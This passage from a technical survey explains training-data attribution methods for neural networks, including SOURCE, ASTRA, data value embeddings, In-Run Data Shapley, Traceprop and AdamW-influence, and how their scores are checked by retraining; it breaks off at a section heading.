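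*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the damping values that real runs imply. One network trained for 20 epochs on 6,144 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. Each of its three segments had 640 steps and an effective learning rate of 0.3, which gives a damping of 1/(0.3 × 640), or 0.0052. Another network trained for three epochs on a version of the dataset with 30% of the labels randomized. Its segments had 96 steps and an effective learning rate of 0.1, which gives a damping of 0.10. The damping that suits the longer run is therefore about 20 times too small for the shorter one.

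### Running SOURCE

In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three equal segments for the early, middle and late parts of training. The procedure works backward, like the exact algorithm:

1. For each segment, average the curvature estimates from its checkpoints, and average the learning rate over its steps. For SGD with momentum 0.9, multiply the learning rate by 10, because each gradient keeps moving the parameters over many steps.
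2. Compute the query gradient at the final parameters.
3. Starting with the last segment, apply $F$ to the query gradient, take the dot product with each training example's average gradient in that segment, and divide by $N$.
4. Multiply the query gradient by $\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H)$ and repeat step 3 for the previous segment.
5. Add up each example's scores from all segments.

SOURCE estimates the curvature with EK-FAC, the Kronecker-factored method that Grosse and colleagues used with the classical formula. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then corrects the estimate by remeasuring the curvature along each of the resulting directions.

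The estimate suits SOURCE because it gives the directions and their curvatures explicitly, so applying the two functions takes only a calculation for each direction. It also has no negative curvatures, which would make the exponential grow very large.

SOURCE needs curvature estimates and training gradients at every checkpoint, so using six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and does the calculation once per segment, so it takes only three times as much. In the earlier Fashion-MNIST comparison, the LDS was 0.30 for the influence function, 0.42 for the faster version and 0.46 for full SOURCE, so the faster version achieved three quarters of the improvement with half the computation.

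Averaging scores over ten independently trained models raised the result to 0.45 for influence functions, 0.48 for the faster version of SOURCE and 0.53 for full SOURCE. Full SOURCE with one model did about as well as influence functions with ten.

### Results near and far from convergence

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modeling, using networks with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. In the first group of tests, the models had trained close to convergence on one dataset. Using a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than the influence function, TracIn and TRAK on every task. With scores averaged over ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

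Influence functions did much worse when training was short. The researchers corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three epochs, to avoid fitting the errors. Influence functions fell behind TracIn, while SOURCE remained the best. SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods even when they used ten.

A test on linear models, which don't have the many separate minima of a neural network, helps isolate the cause. After three epochs, SOURCE with a single segment predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, and the gap narrowed as training continued. When the researchers solved for the exact optimum, influence functions predicted the results well, even when only one training example was removed. The number of training steps therefore matters even for a simple model.

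For each of 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, Bae and colleagues also removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful, then retrained to see whether the prediction became wrong. Removing SOURCE's choices flipped more predictions than removing the other methods' choices, including on CIFAR-10. A method can evidently be best at finding the most influential examples without being best at ranking random halves of the data.

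These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from dividing the run into segments. The influence-function baseline used a damping term of $10^{-8}$, which was meant to prevent numerical problems rather than represent the length of training. On Fashion-MNIST, the learning rate and number of steps limit the response in any direction to 576 times the average gradient, while the baseline allowed up to 100 million times. Setting the damping to $1/(\bar\eta K)$ might have closed part of the gap without any extra checkpoints. Comparing one segment with three is more informative, since both account for the length of training. One segment was often effective, and three usually scored higher.

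### Improving the curvature calculation

Both SOURCE and influence functions depend on how well EK-FAC approximates the curvature. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, it also assumes that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. These simplifications cause errors that more computation doesn't remove.

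An older approach, which Koh and Liang used, avoids these assumptions. To find the vector $x$ that solves $(H+\lambda I)x=b$, where $b$ is the query gradient and $\lambda$ the damping, it starts with a guess and repeatedly reduces the error:

$$x \leftarrow x-\alpha\big[(H+\lambda I)x-b\big].$$

Each round needs only a Hessian-vector product on a random batch. But the steepest direction limits the step size $\alpha$, so progress in flat directions is slow and the solver may need thousands of rounds. Stopping after $J$ rounds adds a damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$, just as stopping training early does, and the user may not realize it. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 rounds, the damping is 0.1, as in the 100-step segment above.

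Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's estimate and corrects it with the same iteration, but multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse. This rescales the steep and flat directions so that they converge at more similar speeds. ASTRA needed 200 rounds in most experiments and 300 for GPT-2.

More accurate solutions improved the LDS in almost every setting, for both influence functions and SOURCE. The improvement was especially large for a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, where ASTRA raised the LDS of influence functions averaged over several models from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC's extra assumptions about convolutional layers may also explain why SOURCE did worse on CIFAR-10 in the earlier tests.

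Wang and colleagues also tested how much the flat directions matter. They computed influence scores using only directions with curvature above 0.1, then lowered the threshold in steps to 0.00001. The scores predicted the results of retraining better as they included flatter directions. Discarding these directions therefore loses useful information, though the undamped classical formula exaggerates their effect.

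ASTRA solves a separate problem for each query, or one per segment for each query when combined with SOURCE. With three segments and 200 rounds per segment, each query takes 600 rounds. This adds modestly to the computation when a search already computes gradients for the entire training set, but the added work grows with the number of queries. The researchers improved only SOURCE's contribution term this way because they found no evidence that a more accurate exponential would help.

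### When one checkpoint is enough

Influence functions can work on neural networks even though they don't account for the training run, which may seem surprising given how much the run matters. One explanation is that unrolled differentiation converges to the classical influence function formula, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved. Their proof is also the best defense of methods that treat gradients and curvature as stationary.

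Their argument follows the shift $r$ that results from giving an example less weight. In continuous time it obeys

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Hr+g.$$

The example's gradient $g$ keeps adding to the shift $r$, while the curvature $H$ shrinks it. Once the parameters settle, $g$ and $H$ stop changing, and the shift stops growing when $Hr=g$. Solving for $r$ gives the classical formula. Except along flat directions, the shifts from early training have decayed by then, so $r$ depends only on the final gradient and curvature.

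The proof requires the learning rates to shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit. In SOURCE's terms, $\bar\eta K$ becomes infinite and the damping disappears. If training instead settles at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to grow without limit.

The classical formula omits the component along flat directions. This component is zero for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. In a small neural-network task, predicting the strength of concrete, the query gradient had only a tiny component along those directions, so the omission barely affected the predictions.

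Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second justification that doesn't follow a training run. They assume that training produces a random model from a distribution concentrated at the lowest values of the loss. They look for the small shift to every model in that distribution that best reproduces the distribution of models trained without a given example. To leading order, the best shift is the influence function. This result requires the example's loss to be the same at all the global minima.

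On this account, influence functions predict how a collection of models would change, not how one particular run would. A small change to the data can send a run to a different region of parameter space, which can't be predicted from a local shift. In one experiment, predictions for single removals had almost no correlation with individual retrained models, but the averages over many random seeds correlated very well.

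Predicting the whole distribution can also pick out different examples than predicting only the average. In a small regression task, removing one data point changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether this view is useful in practice by removing 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the training data of a vision transformer, an image classifier whose architecture was originally developed for text. They chose the images using either one model's influence scores or the average scores of ten models. Both methods improved test accuracy over training on all the images, and the averaged scores improved it more. But averaging also reduces errors in the scores themselves, so the result is better evidence for using several models than for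 the theory behind doing so.

### When segments are worth the computation

Segments are useful when the gradients or curvature change during training and the final model retains some of what it learned earlier. The exponential gives a rough check of the second condition. In the 20-epoch Fashion-MNIST run, the last segment preserves about 2% of an earlier shift along a direction with curvature 0.02, but 83% along one with curvature 0.001. The earlier segments therefore affect the final model mainly through the flatter directions.

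For a model that has trained for many epochs on one dataset, the final checkpoint with a damping of $1/(\bar\eta K)$ is a sensible starting point. Extra computation may be better used for ASTRA, particularly for convolutional networks, or for averaging over more trained models. Three segments are easier to justify when training stopped after a few epochs, and are also useful when the model trained on different datasets in turn.

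Bae and colleagues warn that three segments may be too few for SOURCE to approximate single-epoch pretraining of a large language model, because the gradients and curvature may change drastically during such a run. More segments would follow the changes better but would need more checkpoints and computation. The researchers did not settle how to choose the segment boundaries automatically, and their largest test was on GPT-2, which was already pretrained.

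SOURCE also averages over an example's possible positions within a segment, so its estimate is the same whether the example appeared at the segment's first step or its last. Someone investigating one particular run may need to distinguish these cases, which an exact method such as MAGIC can do.

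## Recording each example's influence during training

MAGIC needs another backward pass through training for each query. In their 2024 work on temporal dependence, Wang and colleagues proposed data value embeddings, which need only one dot product for each new query. Like MAGIC, this method accounts for the exact step at which the model trained on an example, but it requires the developer to save compressed gradients during training.

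### Separating the example from the query

In the unrolled formula for single-occurrence removal, only the query gradient depends on the query. The rest is the predicted shift in the final parameters, which Wang and colleagues compute once per example and store as its embedding:

$$e_m = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_s), \qquad \text{change in query} \approx \nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top e_m.$$

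Hara and colleagues never had to form the matrix product, because they started from a query and carried a single vector backward. Without a query, that shortcut is unavailable. Wang and colleagues instead replace each Hessian with an average of gradient outer products, which they call the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation:

$$H_k \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_k} g_i g_i^\top,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ when the model trained on it. Multiplying $g_i g_i^\top$ by a vector gives $g_i$ scaled by its dot product with that vector, so the curvature calculation needs only gradients that training already computes.

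The approximation is meant for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, and it can be far off for a single example. Suppose a two-class logistic regression gives one label a probability of 90%. The outer product is a ninth of the true curvature if that label is correct, and nine times the true curvature if the other label is. These errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs.

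With this approximation, one backward pass produces every embedding:

1. Start at the last training step with a matrix $M$ of zeros.
2. For each example in the batch, compute $e_i = \frac{\eta}{B}(g_i - Mg_i)$.
3. Add $e_i g_i^\top$ to $M$ for every example in the batch, then move to the previous step and repeat from 2.

Writing out $M$ gives the recursion

$$e_m = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\Big[g_m - \sum_{k>s}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_k}(g_i^\top g_m)\,e_i\Big].$$

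### How later examples reduce influence

Each later example subtracts from an earlier one's embedding in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. For instance, with batches of one example and a learning rate of 0.5, an early example with gradient (1, 0) has the embedding (0.5, 0) if nothing follows it. One later example with the same gradient reduces this to (0.25, 0), but one with gradient (0, 1) leaves it unchanged.

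Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing. It loses influence if many similar documents follow, because the model could learn the same things from them, and keeps more of its influence if few follow.

A later document that pushes the model in the opposite direction can reduce an earlier document's influence as much as a copy would. In the numerical example, a later gradient of (−1, 0) also halves the early embedding, because the two minus signs cancel. Even a copy makes little difference if the model already predicts it well, because its gradient is then small.

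### Capturing and compressing the gradients

Training normally computes only the batch's combined gradient, and a separate backward pass for each example would be far too slow. But in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Ordinary backpropagation already computes both vectors for every example.

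For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two vectors hold 2,000 numbers, compared with a million for the full gradient. A text example has a pair of vectors for each token, so a 500-token example takes as many numbers as the full gradient.

Wang and colleagues therefore also multiply each vector by a small random matrix before storing the result. This random projection shortens the vectors while roughly preserving their dot products, which the recursion uses. In their language-model experiments, they kept 1,024 numbers per layer for each example. They also ignore interactions between layers, so each layer has its own $M$ with about a million entries. For a model with 410 million parameters, a single uncompressed $M$ would have 170 quadrillion entries.

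The backward pass still has to go through the steps one at a time. Influence checkpointing splits it into stretches that separate processors can handle at once:

1. Choose several evenly spaced checkpoints.
2. For each stretch between checkpoints, run the recursion backward from the end of the stretch. This gives each example's influence on the model at that point.
3. Also compute the stretch's own product of $I-\eta H$ factors, which describes how the stretch changes an earlier displacement.
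4. Multiply each embedding by the products for all later stretches to get its influence on the final model.

With ten stretches and enough processors, the backward pass takes about a tenth of the time. Unlike SOURCE, influence checkpointing doesn't treat gradients or curvature as constant within a stretch. Multiplying by only some of the later products gives an example's influence on an intermediate checkpoint. Wang and colleagues used this to study how influence changes over training.

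### Computation and accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured the computation their method needs on Pythia-410M, a language model they trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. They compared it with LoGRA, an efficient version of influence functions that also stores projected vectors. Both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space and answered queries at the same speed.

Data value embeddings processed 668 training examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, which recomputes every training gradient at the final model. The backward pass used 0.84 gigabytes of GPU memory, but memory use peaked at 64.6 gigabytes when capturing the gradients during training, about the same as LoGRA.

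The accuracy tests were much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then retrained them with the same batch order, leaving out one of 100 randomly chosen examples each time. For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.82 when they removed an example from the last epoch only, and 0.68 when they removed it from every epoch and added up its embeddings. The effect of removal from the last epoch is easier to predict because fewer updates follow.

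These tests used plain SGD, and the main one used full gradients, but the language-model runs used AdamW and projected gradients. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the scores on Pythia are accurate. Wang and colleagues treat SGD as a stand-in for AdamW, but Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy.

The error bound mentioned earlier adds little reassurance. It requires the learning rate at step $t$ to be $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ for some constant $C$, and the curvature to be at most $\Lambda/\sqrt{t}$. If no example's gradient is longer than $G$, and $L$ limits how quickly the Hessian changes as the parameters move, then

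$$\text{error in the parameter shift} \leq \frac{32}{3}\,G^2C^3L\,e^{C\Lambda}.$$

The bound doesn't grow with the number of steps $T$, largely because the learning-rate condition keeps the sum of the learning rates to at most $2C$. A longer run therefore can't move the parameters any farther. Quadrupling $T$ halves the step that any one example causes. In a long enough run, the bound is larger than the effect, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy it. The bound also assumes exact Hessians, so it doesn't cover the errors from outer products or random projection.

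### In-Run Data Shapley

In-Run Data Shapley also scores examples during training, but it divides the improvement in the loss among them instead of predicting the effect of removing them. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join, over every order in which the team could assemble.

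Applying this rule to a whole training run would require retraining on a vast number of subsets. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) applies it to one step at a time. For a subset $S$ of the batch at step $k$, the payoff is the change in the query if only those examples contribute to the update:

$$U_k(S) = \phi\Big(\theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k)\Big) - \phi(\theta_k).$$

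An example's score is the sum of its shares over all steps. If we treat the query as linear over one step, the first-order share is $-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla\phi(\theta_k)^\top\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k)$, which is TracIn's formula with the sign reversed. A second-order version adds the query's curvature, which lets near-copies in the same batch share credit. When the researchers trained GPT-2, the first-order version's error in predicting the query's change over one step was generally below 10%, and the second-order version's was below 4%.

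A method that is accurate over one step may not be accurate for the final model. Every payoff is computed from the parameters of the original run, so leaving an example out at one step never changes the parameters that the next step starts from. The method therefore leaves out any change that later training makes to the example's effect, including erasing it.

An early example can get credit for a large fall in loss that would mostly have happened without it, as in the three-point example. Near-copies in different batches don't share credit, whereas an embedding accounts for later copies.

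The method is fast because it can often compute the dot product of two gradients in a linear layer without forming either gradient. It multiplies the dot product of the layer's inputs by the dot product of the gradients at its outputs. The first-order version trained GPT-2 at close to normal speed, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

The scores were also useful for filtering the training data. The second-order version gave about 16% of the training texts a negative value. After the researchers removed the texts with negative values and retrained GPT-2, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

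The original In-Run Data Shapley method assumes SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that under Adam, the original method's scores can correlate as weakly as 0.11 with true contributions. The paper's version for Adam reached a correlation above 0.99, and training ran at about 95% of normal speed. This version still adds up contributions from separate steps, so it doesn't follow an example's effect through later training.

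### Traceprop

Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, combines gradients from the training run with a curvature correction like the one in the classical formula. The software compresses each example's gradient during the backward pass and keeps it for later queries. During the same pass, it accumulates two small matrices per layer, $\hat A$ and $\hat G$, which describe how the layer's inputs and output gradients vary. If $S_i$ is the example's compressed gradient for a layer and $S_q$ is the query's, the layer contributes

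$$\operatorname{tr}\big(S_q^\top\hat G^{-1}S_i\hat A^{-1}\big)$$

to the score. This is a dot product that gives more weight to directions with low curvature.

Traceprop doesn't model the updates that follow an example. Its two matrices combine statistics from the whole run, and timing affects the score only because the example's gradient comes from the step at which the model trained on it. An early example with a large gradient can therefore keep a high score even if later training erased its effect. Nautiyal describes the contribution as "systems, not a new estimator".

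The main advantage is low overhead. When Nautiyal fine-tuned low-rank adapters on Pythia-1B, recording added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for LoGRA's software in its fastest configuration. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the increases were 11.3% and 27.0%.

On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop and LoGRA had almost identical linear datamodeling scores, 0.641 and 0.639. The comparison included no method that tracks later updates, so it doesn't show how much accuracy Traceprop loses by ignoring them. In a separate test of finding mislabeled examples, ranking examples by Traceprop's scores did no better than ranking them by the length of their gradients.

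### What to decide before training

| Method | Choices to make before training | Accepts new queries later? | Models later updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data value embeddings | Layers to track, type and size of compression | Yes | Yes |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Validation examples, first- or second-order version | Only approximately, from saved checkpoints | No |
| Traceprop | Layers to track, size of compression | Yes | No |

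For data value embeddings, the type of gradient compression depends on the optimizer. Random projection works for the SGD recursion because the recursion uses only sums and dot products of gradients. It doesn't work for AdamW, which rescales each parameter separately, because a projection mixes the parameters together. Deng and colleagues therefore keep the gradients for a random subset of parameters, along with AdamW's running averages at every step. A developer who saves only projected gradients can't switch to the AdamW version later.

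The developer must keep the random matrices or the list of selected parameters used for compression, because each query gradient must be compressed the same way. They also need the learning rates and a record of which example each stored gradient belongs to. They must store a separate record each time an example appears, so three epochs take three times as much storage as one.

Without these records, a developer can rerun training with the same batches and random values and record the gradients then. If only checkpoints are available, Wang and colleagues suggest treating all the updates between two consecutive checkpoints as one, and computing each example's gradient at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that example. For a run of 100,000 steps with 100 checkpoints, this treats every 1,000 updates as one and loses the order of the examples within them.

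## Checking scores by retraining and finding the source of error

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests attribution scores by retraining models on random subsets of the data. For methods that follow one run, such as MAGIC and data value embeddings, the retraining should differ from the original run only in which examples are removed.

### A checking procedure

1. Save the parameters, optimizer state, batch order and random seeds at the start of the stretch of training that the scores cover.
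2. Rerun that stretch with nothing removed. Any change in the query value shows how much noise the hardware adds.
3. Draw random subsets of the training examples, for instance 50 subsets of 1% each.
4. Retrain from the saved state once per subset, multiplying the removed examples' losses by zero.
5. For each query, compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes, and check that their signs and sizes agree.
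6. Score the same subsets with a cheap method and compare.

*Bergson* removes examples by multiplying their losses by zero, which leaves every other example in its original batch. The single-example test in *LoRIF* instead took the example out of its batch of eight and left later batches unchanged. If the training code averages the loss over the remaining examples, each of the other seven gets a weight of 1/7 instead of 1/8, so the test also measures the effect of that extra weight. Larger deletions can shorten the run. When *LoRIF* deleted up to 25% of the data and kept the number of epochs fixed, the model trained for up to 25% fewer steps. *LoRIF* therefore compared models retrained after deletions of equal size with each other, as well as with the model trained on all the data.

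The number of subsets determines how small a correlation the test can detect. Even if the scores were useless, the rank correlation over $n$ subsets would typically differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.30 for 12 subsets and 0.15 for 48. Subset size also matters. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), which trains models on random subsets of the data, warns that small subsets give too little signal, while large ones take nearly as much computation as training on everything.

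The sign of a score is easy to get wrong because some software reports the effect of including an example and some reports the effect of removing it. Lee and colleagues checked the sign of their scores by correlating them with the measured changes for 32 combinations of query and training stretch, and every correlation had the expected sign. In the stretch with the smallest effects, removing 1% of the data typically changed the loss by 0.000006, about six times the precision of the loss calculation.

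As a baseline that needs little compute, Lee and colleagues took the dot product of each example's gradient and the query's gradient at a single checkpoint. In six tests on models learning arithmetic, the baseline's LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. Its rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful data and web text among the most harmful, so the problem was visible only after retraining.

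### Three sources of error

When scores fail the check, the next step is to find out why. Deng and colleagues divide the errors of run-following methods into three classes:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the real training procedure, for example its optimizer, batches or learning rates.
- Algorithm errors come from the method's own approximations, such as treating the effect of a removal as linear.
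- System errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat calculations exactly. They affect retraining as well, so no attribution method can remove them.

A developer can avoid most configuration errors by using the batches and learning rates in the training log. The optimizer is harder to match. In the SGD formula, an example's effect on the parameters is proportional to its gradient, but this doesn't hold for AdamW, which divides by the size of recent gradients.

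For example, a model might have one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay. If the first batch has two examples with gradients 3 and 1, the batch gradient is their average, 2. Removing the second example but still dividing by 2 gives 1.5. This would shorten SGD's step from 0.2 to 0.15. AdamW divides the running average of the gradient by the square root of the running average of its square. On the first step, after the usual correction for averages that start at zero, this ratio is 2/2 with the example and 1.5/1.5 without it, so AdamW moves the parameter by 0.1 either way.

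Removing the example still changes both running averages, which affect the next step. If the second batch has a gradient of 1, and the averages keep 90% and 95% of their previous values at each step, the second move is 0.0939 with the example and 0.0975 without it. The removal therefore lengthens the total move by about 0.004, whereas the SGD formula predicted a decrease of 0.05. The mismatch is usually less extreme later in training, when the averages include gradients from many batches.

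### Following a removal through AdamW

Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, tracks how a removal shifts the parameters and both running averages. Let a dot mark the rate at which a quantity changes as we remove the example, and a hat mark an average after Adam's correction. If the example $z_m$ is in the batch at step $s$, the removal first changes the batch gradient, by $\dot g_s = -\nabla L(z_m,\theta_s)/B$. At later steps the gradient changes only because the parameters have shifted, so $\dot g_k = H_k\dot\theta_k$. The shifts then follow

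$$\dot m_{k+1} = \beta_1\dot m_k + (1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_k, \qquad \dot v_{k+1} = \beta_2\dot v_k + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_k\,\dot g_k,$$

$$\dot\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta_k\lambda)\,\dot\theta_k - \eta_k\left(\frac{\dot{\hat m}_{k+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{k+1}}+\epsilon} - \frac{\hat m_{k+1}\,\dot{\hat v}_{k+1}}{2\sqrt{\hat v_{k+1}}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat v_{k+1}}+\epsilon\big)^2}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight decay and the products and fractions apply to each parameter separately. The first fraction is the effect of changing the average gradient, and the second is the effect of changing the number that AdamW divides by. On the first step of the example above, the two fractions cancel, so the parameter doesn't shift.

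MAGIC also differentiates through both averages. AdamW-influence does so with data value embeddings, storing a vector for each example and using the same outer-product approximation of the Hessian. The matrix it carries backward must cover three sets of shifts instead of one, which triples the memory for that matrix and the computation per step, but the stored vectors stay the same size.

### Accuracy with the right optimizer

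Deng and colleagues compared AdamW-influence with the SGD formula on models trained with AdamW. They measured the true effect of removing a single occurrence of an example, for 200 randomly chosen examples on the handwritten-digit models and 50 on the language models. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

| Model and training data | Steps | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
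|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 78 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 78 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, 512 passages of 128 tokens | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, 512 passages of 256 tokens | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
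| GPT-2, 1,024 passages of 256 tokens | 96 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | 96 | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

AdamW-influence was more accurate in every setting, and on GPT-2 it roughly doubled the correlation. It was still inaccurate for the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, where the correlation rose sixfold but only reached 0.09.

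The improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, not from AdamW-influence being a better formula for any optimizer. Deng and colleagues showed this by training the digit models with SGD. On the fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula then scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored 0.05.

These runs are very short. In the Llama run, the learning rate was set to rise gradually from a low value over a 100-step warm-up, but the run ended after 64 steps, before reaching the rate in the table.

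### Why learning rate and remaining steps matter

On the fully connected network, nearly all the error that remained after the optimizer correction came from misestimating the final shift in the parameters.

To estimate that shift, the method replaces each update with a straight-line approximation around the original run. The altered run has slightly different parameters, and the approximation gets worse roughly with the square of that difference. Let $e_k$ be the error in the estimated shift before step $k$, $r_k$ the new error from that step's approximation, and $A_k$ the matrix that describes how the update changes with the parameters. Then

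$$e_{k+1} \approx (I-A_k)\,e_k - r_k.$$

A higher learning rate makes each $r_k$ larger, and each step after the removal adds another $r_k$. If the model saw an example at the last step, almost no error builds up.

In the GPT-2 runs, training for more steps lowered the correlation much more at a higher learning rate. When doubling the number of 256-token passages lengthened the run from 48 to 96 steps, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001. Deng and colleagues also ranked examples within single batches of the digit runs. The predicted rankings were almost perfect at all three learning rates tested for batches near the end of training, but were worse for earlier batches.

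However, some of the error must have another cause. If the linear approximation were the only problem, a tiny learning rate would bring the correlation close to 1. On the fully connected network, the correlation reaches 0.95 at a learning rate of 0.000001. On the convolutional network, it is only 0.77, slightly below its value at a rate ten times higher. Curvature hardly matters when the steps are so small, so the most likely cause is that the calculation for that network used only a random subset of the parameters. The measured error in the shift also includes any error from replacing the Hessian with outer products.

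### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate which examples have the largest errors from the original run alone. For parameter $i$, the new error at step $k$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_k\left(\frac{\|\dot\theta_k\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{k,i}}} + \frac{[H_k\dot\theta_k]_i^2}{\hat v_{k,i}}\right).$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss surface and would exist with any optimizer, while the second comes from AdamW's division by the size of recent gradients. The error proxy is the sum of these errors from the example's step to the end of training. It assumes that each error reaches the end of training unchanged. Computing it requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step for each example.

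Deng and colleagues compared the proxy with the true errors for all 4,992 training examples in each of four digit runs. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.89, so the proxy is good at finding the examples with the largest absolute errors.

The proxy is less useful for finding scores that are wrong relative to their size. Its formula contains the square of the estimated shift, so an influential example gets a high error estimate even if its score is fairly accurate in percentage terms. Examples from early in the run also have more steps over which to accumulate errors, which probably accounts for part of the correlation. A developer can use the proxy to choose which scores to check first by retraining, but not as a substitute for that check.

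### Can a long run be predictable?

Errors that build up with every step raise the question of whether any method can work over a long run. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argued that influence functions can predict only a limited number of steps. They considered two runs with the same batch order whose losses differ by a small weight change $\varepsilon$. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over the run, they proved that

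$$\text{distance between the final parameters} \leq C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),$$

where $A$ limits how steep and how curved the loss can be, and $C$ how much the weight change affects the gradient.

The upper bound could be much larger than the actual distance from the original run, so they measured that distance. They continued training the language model BERT and a ResNet from intermediate checkpoints, giving 16 training examples extra weight. The distance did grow exponentially with the summed learning rate.

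They then lowered one training example's weight by 0.01 and compared the resulting loss changes with influence scores from the starting checkpoint. They repeated this for 32 examples. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes well for a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

This is weaker evidence against MAGIC than against methods that use a single checkpoint. The scores contained no information about the later updates, so they would have become outdated even if the effects had stayed linear. The bound is also proportional to $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't rule out accurate predictions for small enough weight changes. But exponential growth can mean that these changes have to be much smaller than the change from removing an example.

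### Why full-run scores overflowed

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on a much longer run, using models whose training data they controlled. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on a mixture of half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats:

- worked examples that show every intermediate result
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in words
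- code traces, which carry out the steps as lines of code

The training data included single operations and some two-step calculations, such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 add-then-multiply problems in the same layout as the worked examples. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, so the ability must have come from the synthetic data. An 86-million-parameter model solved 189, and a 152-million-parameter model solved all 200. Each query was the loss on a held-out answer, and each score covered a block of 512 tokens.

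When Lee and colleagues ran MAGIC over all 30,518 training steps of the 86-million-parameter model, 44.7% of the block scores were infinite or undefined. The vector $\Delta_k$ that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step.

That sounds small, but it compounds. Starting from a length of 1, the vector would reach

$$1.004^{30{,}518}\approx 10^{53} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.005^{30{,}518}\approx 10^{66}.$$

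The vector would exceed the largest 32-bit number, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, after about 22,000 steps at the lower rate and 18,000 at the higher one. The first 27% to 42% of training would then have no finite scores, which is close to the 44.7% that Lee and colleagues observed.

Using 64-bit numbers, which go up to about $10^{308}$, would prevent the overflow but wouldn't make the predictions useful. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, far more than removing one block of text could change the loss, so the linear approximation had failed well before the numbers overflowed.

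Lee and colleagues also tried clipping, which shrinks the vector whenever it gets too long and doesn't affect the training run. All the scores became finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used only 12 subsets, too few to distinguish correlations this weak from zero, but an LDS near 0.9 would almost certainly have been detectable. Clipping probably can't recover the right scores, because it reduces scores from early steps by a different factor than scores from steps near the end.

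### Short windows

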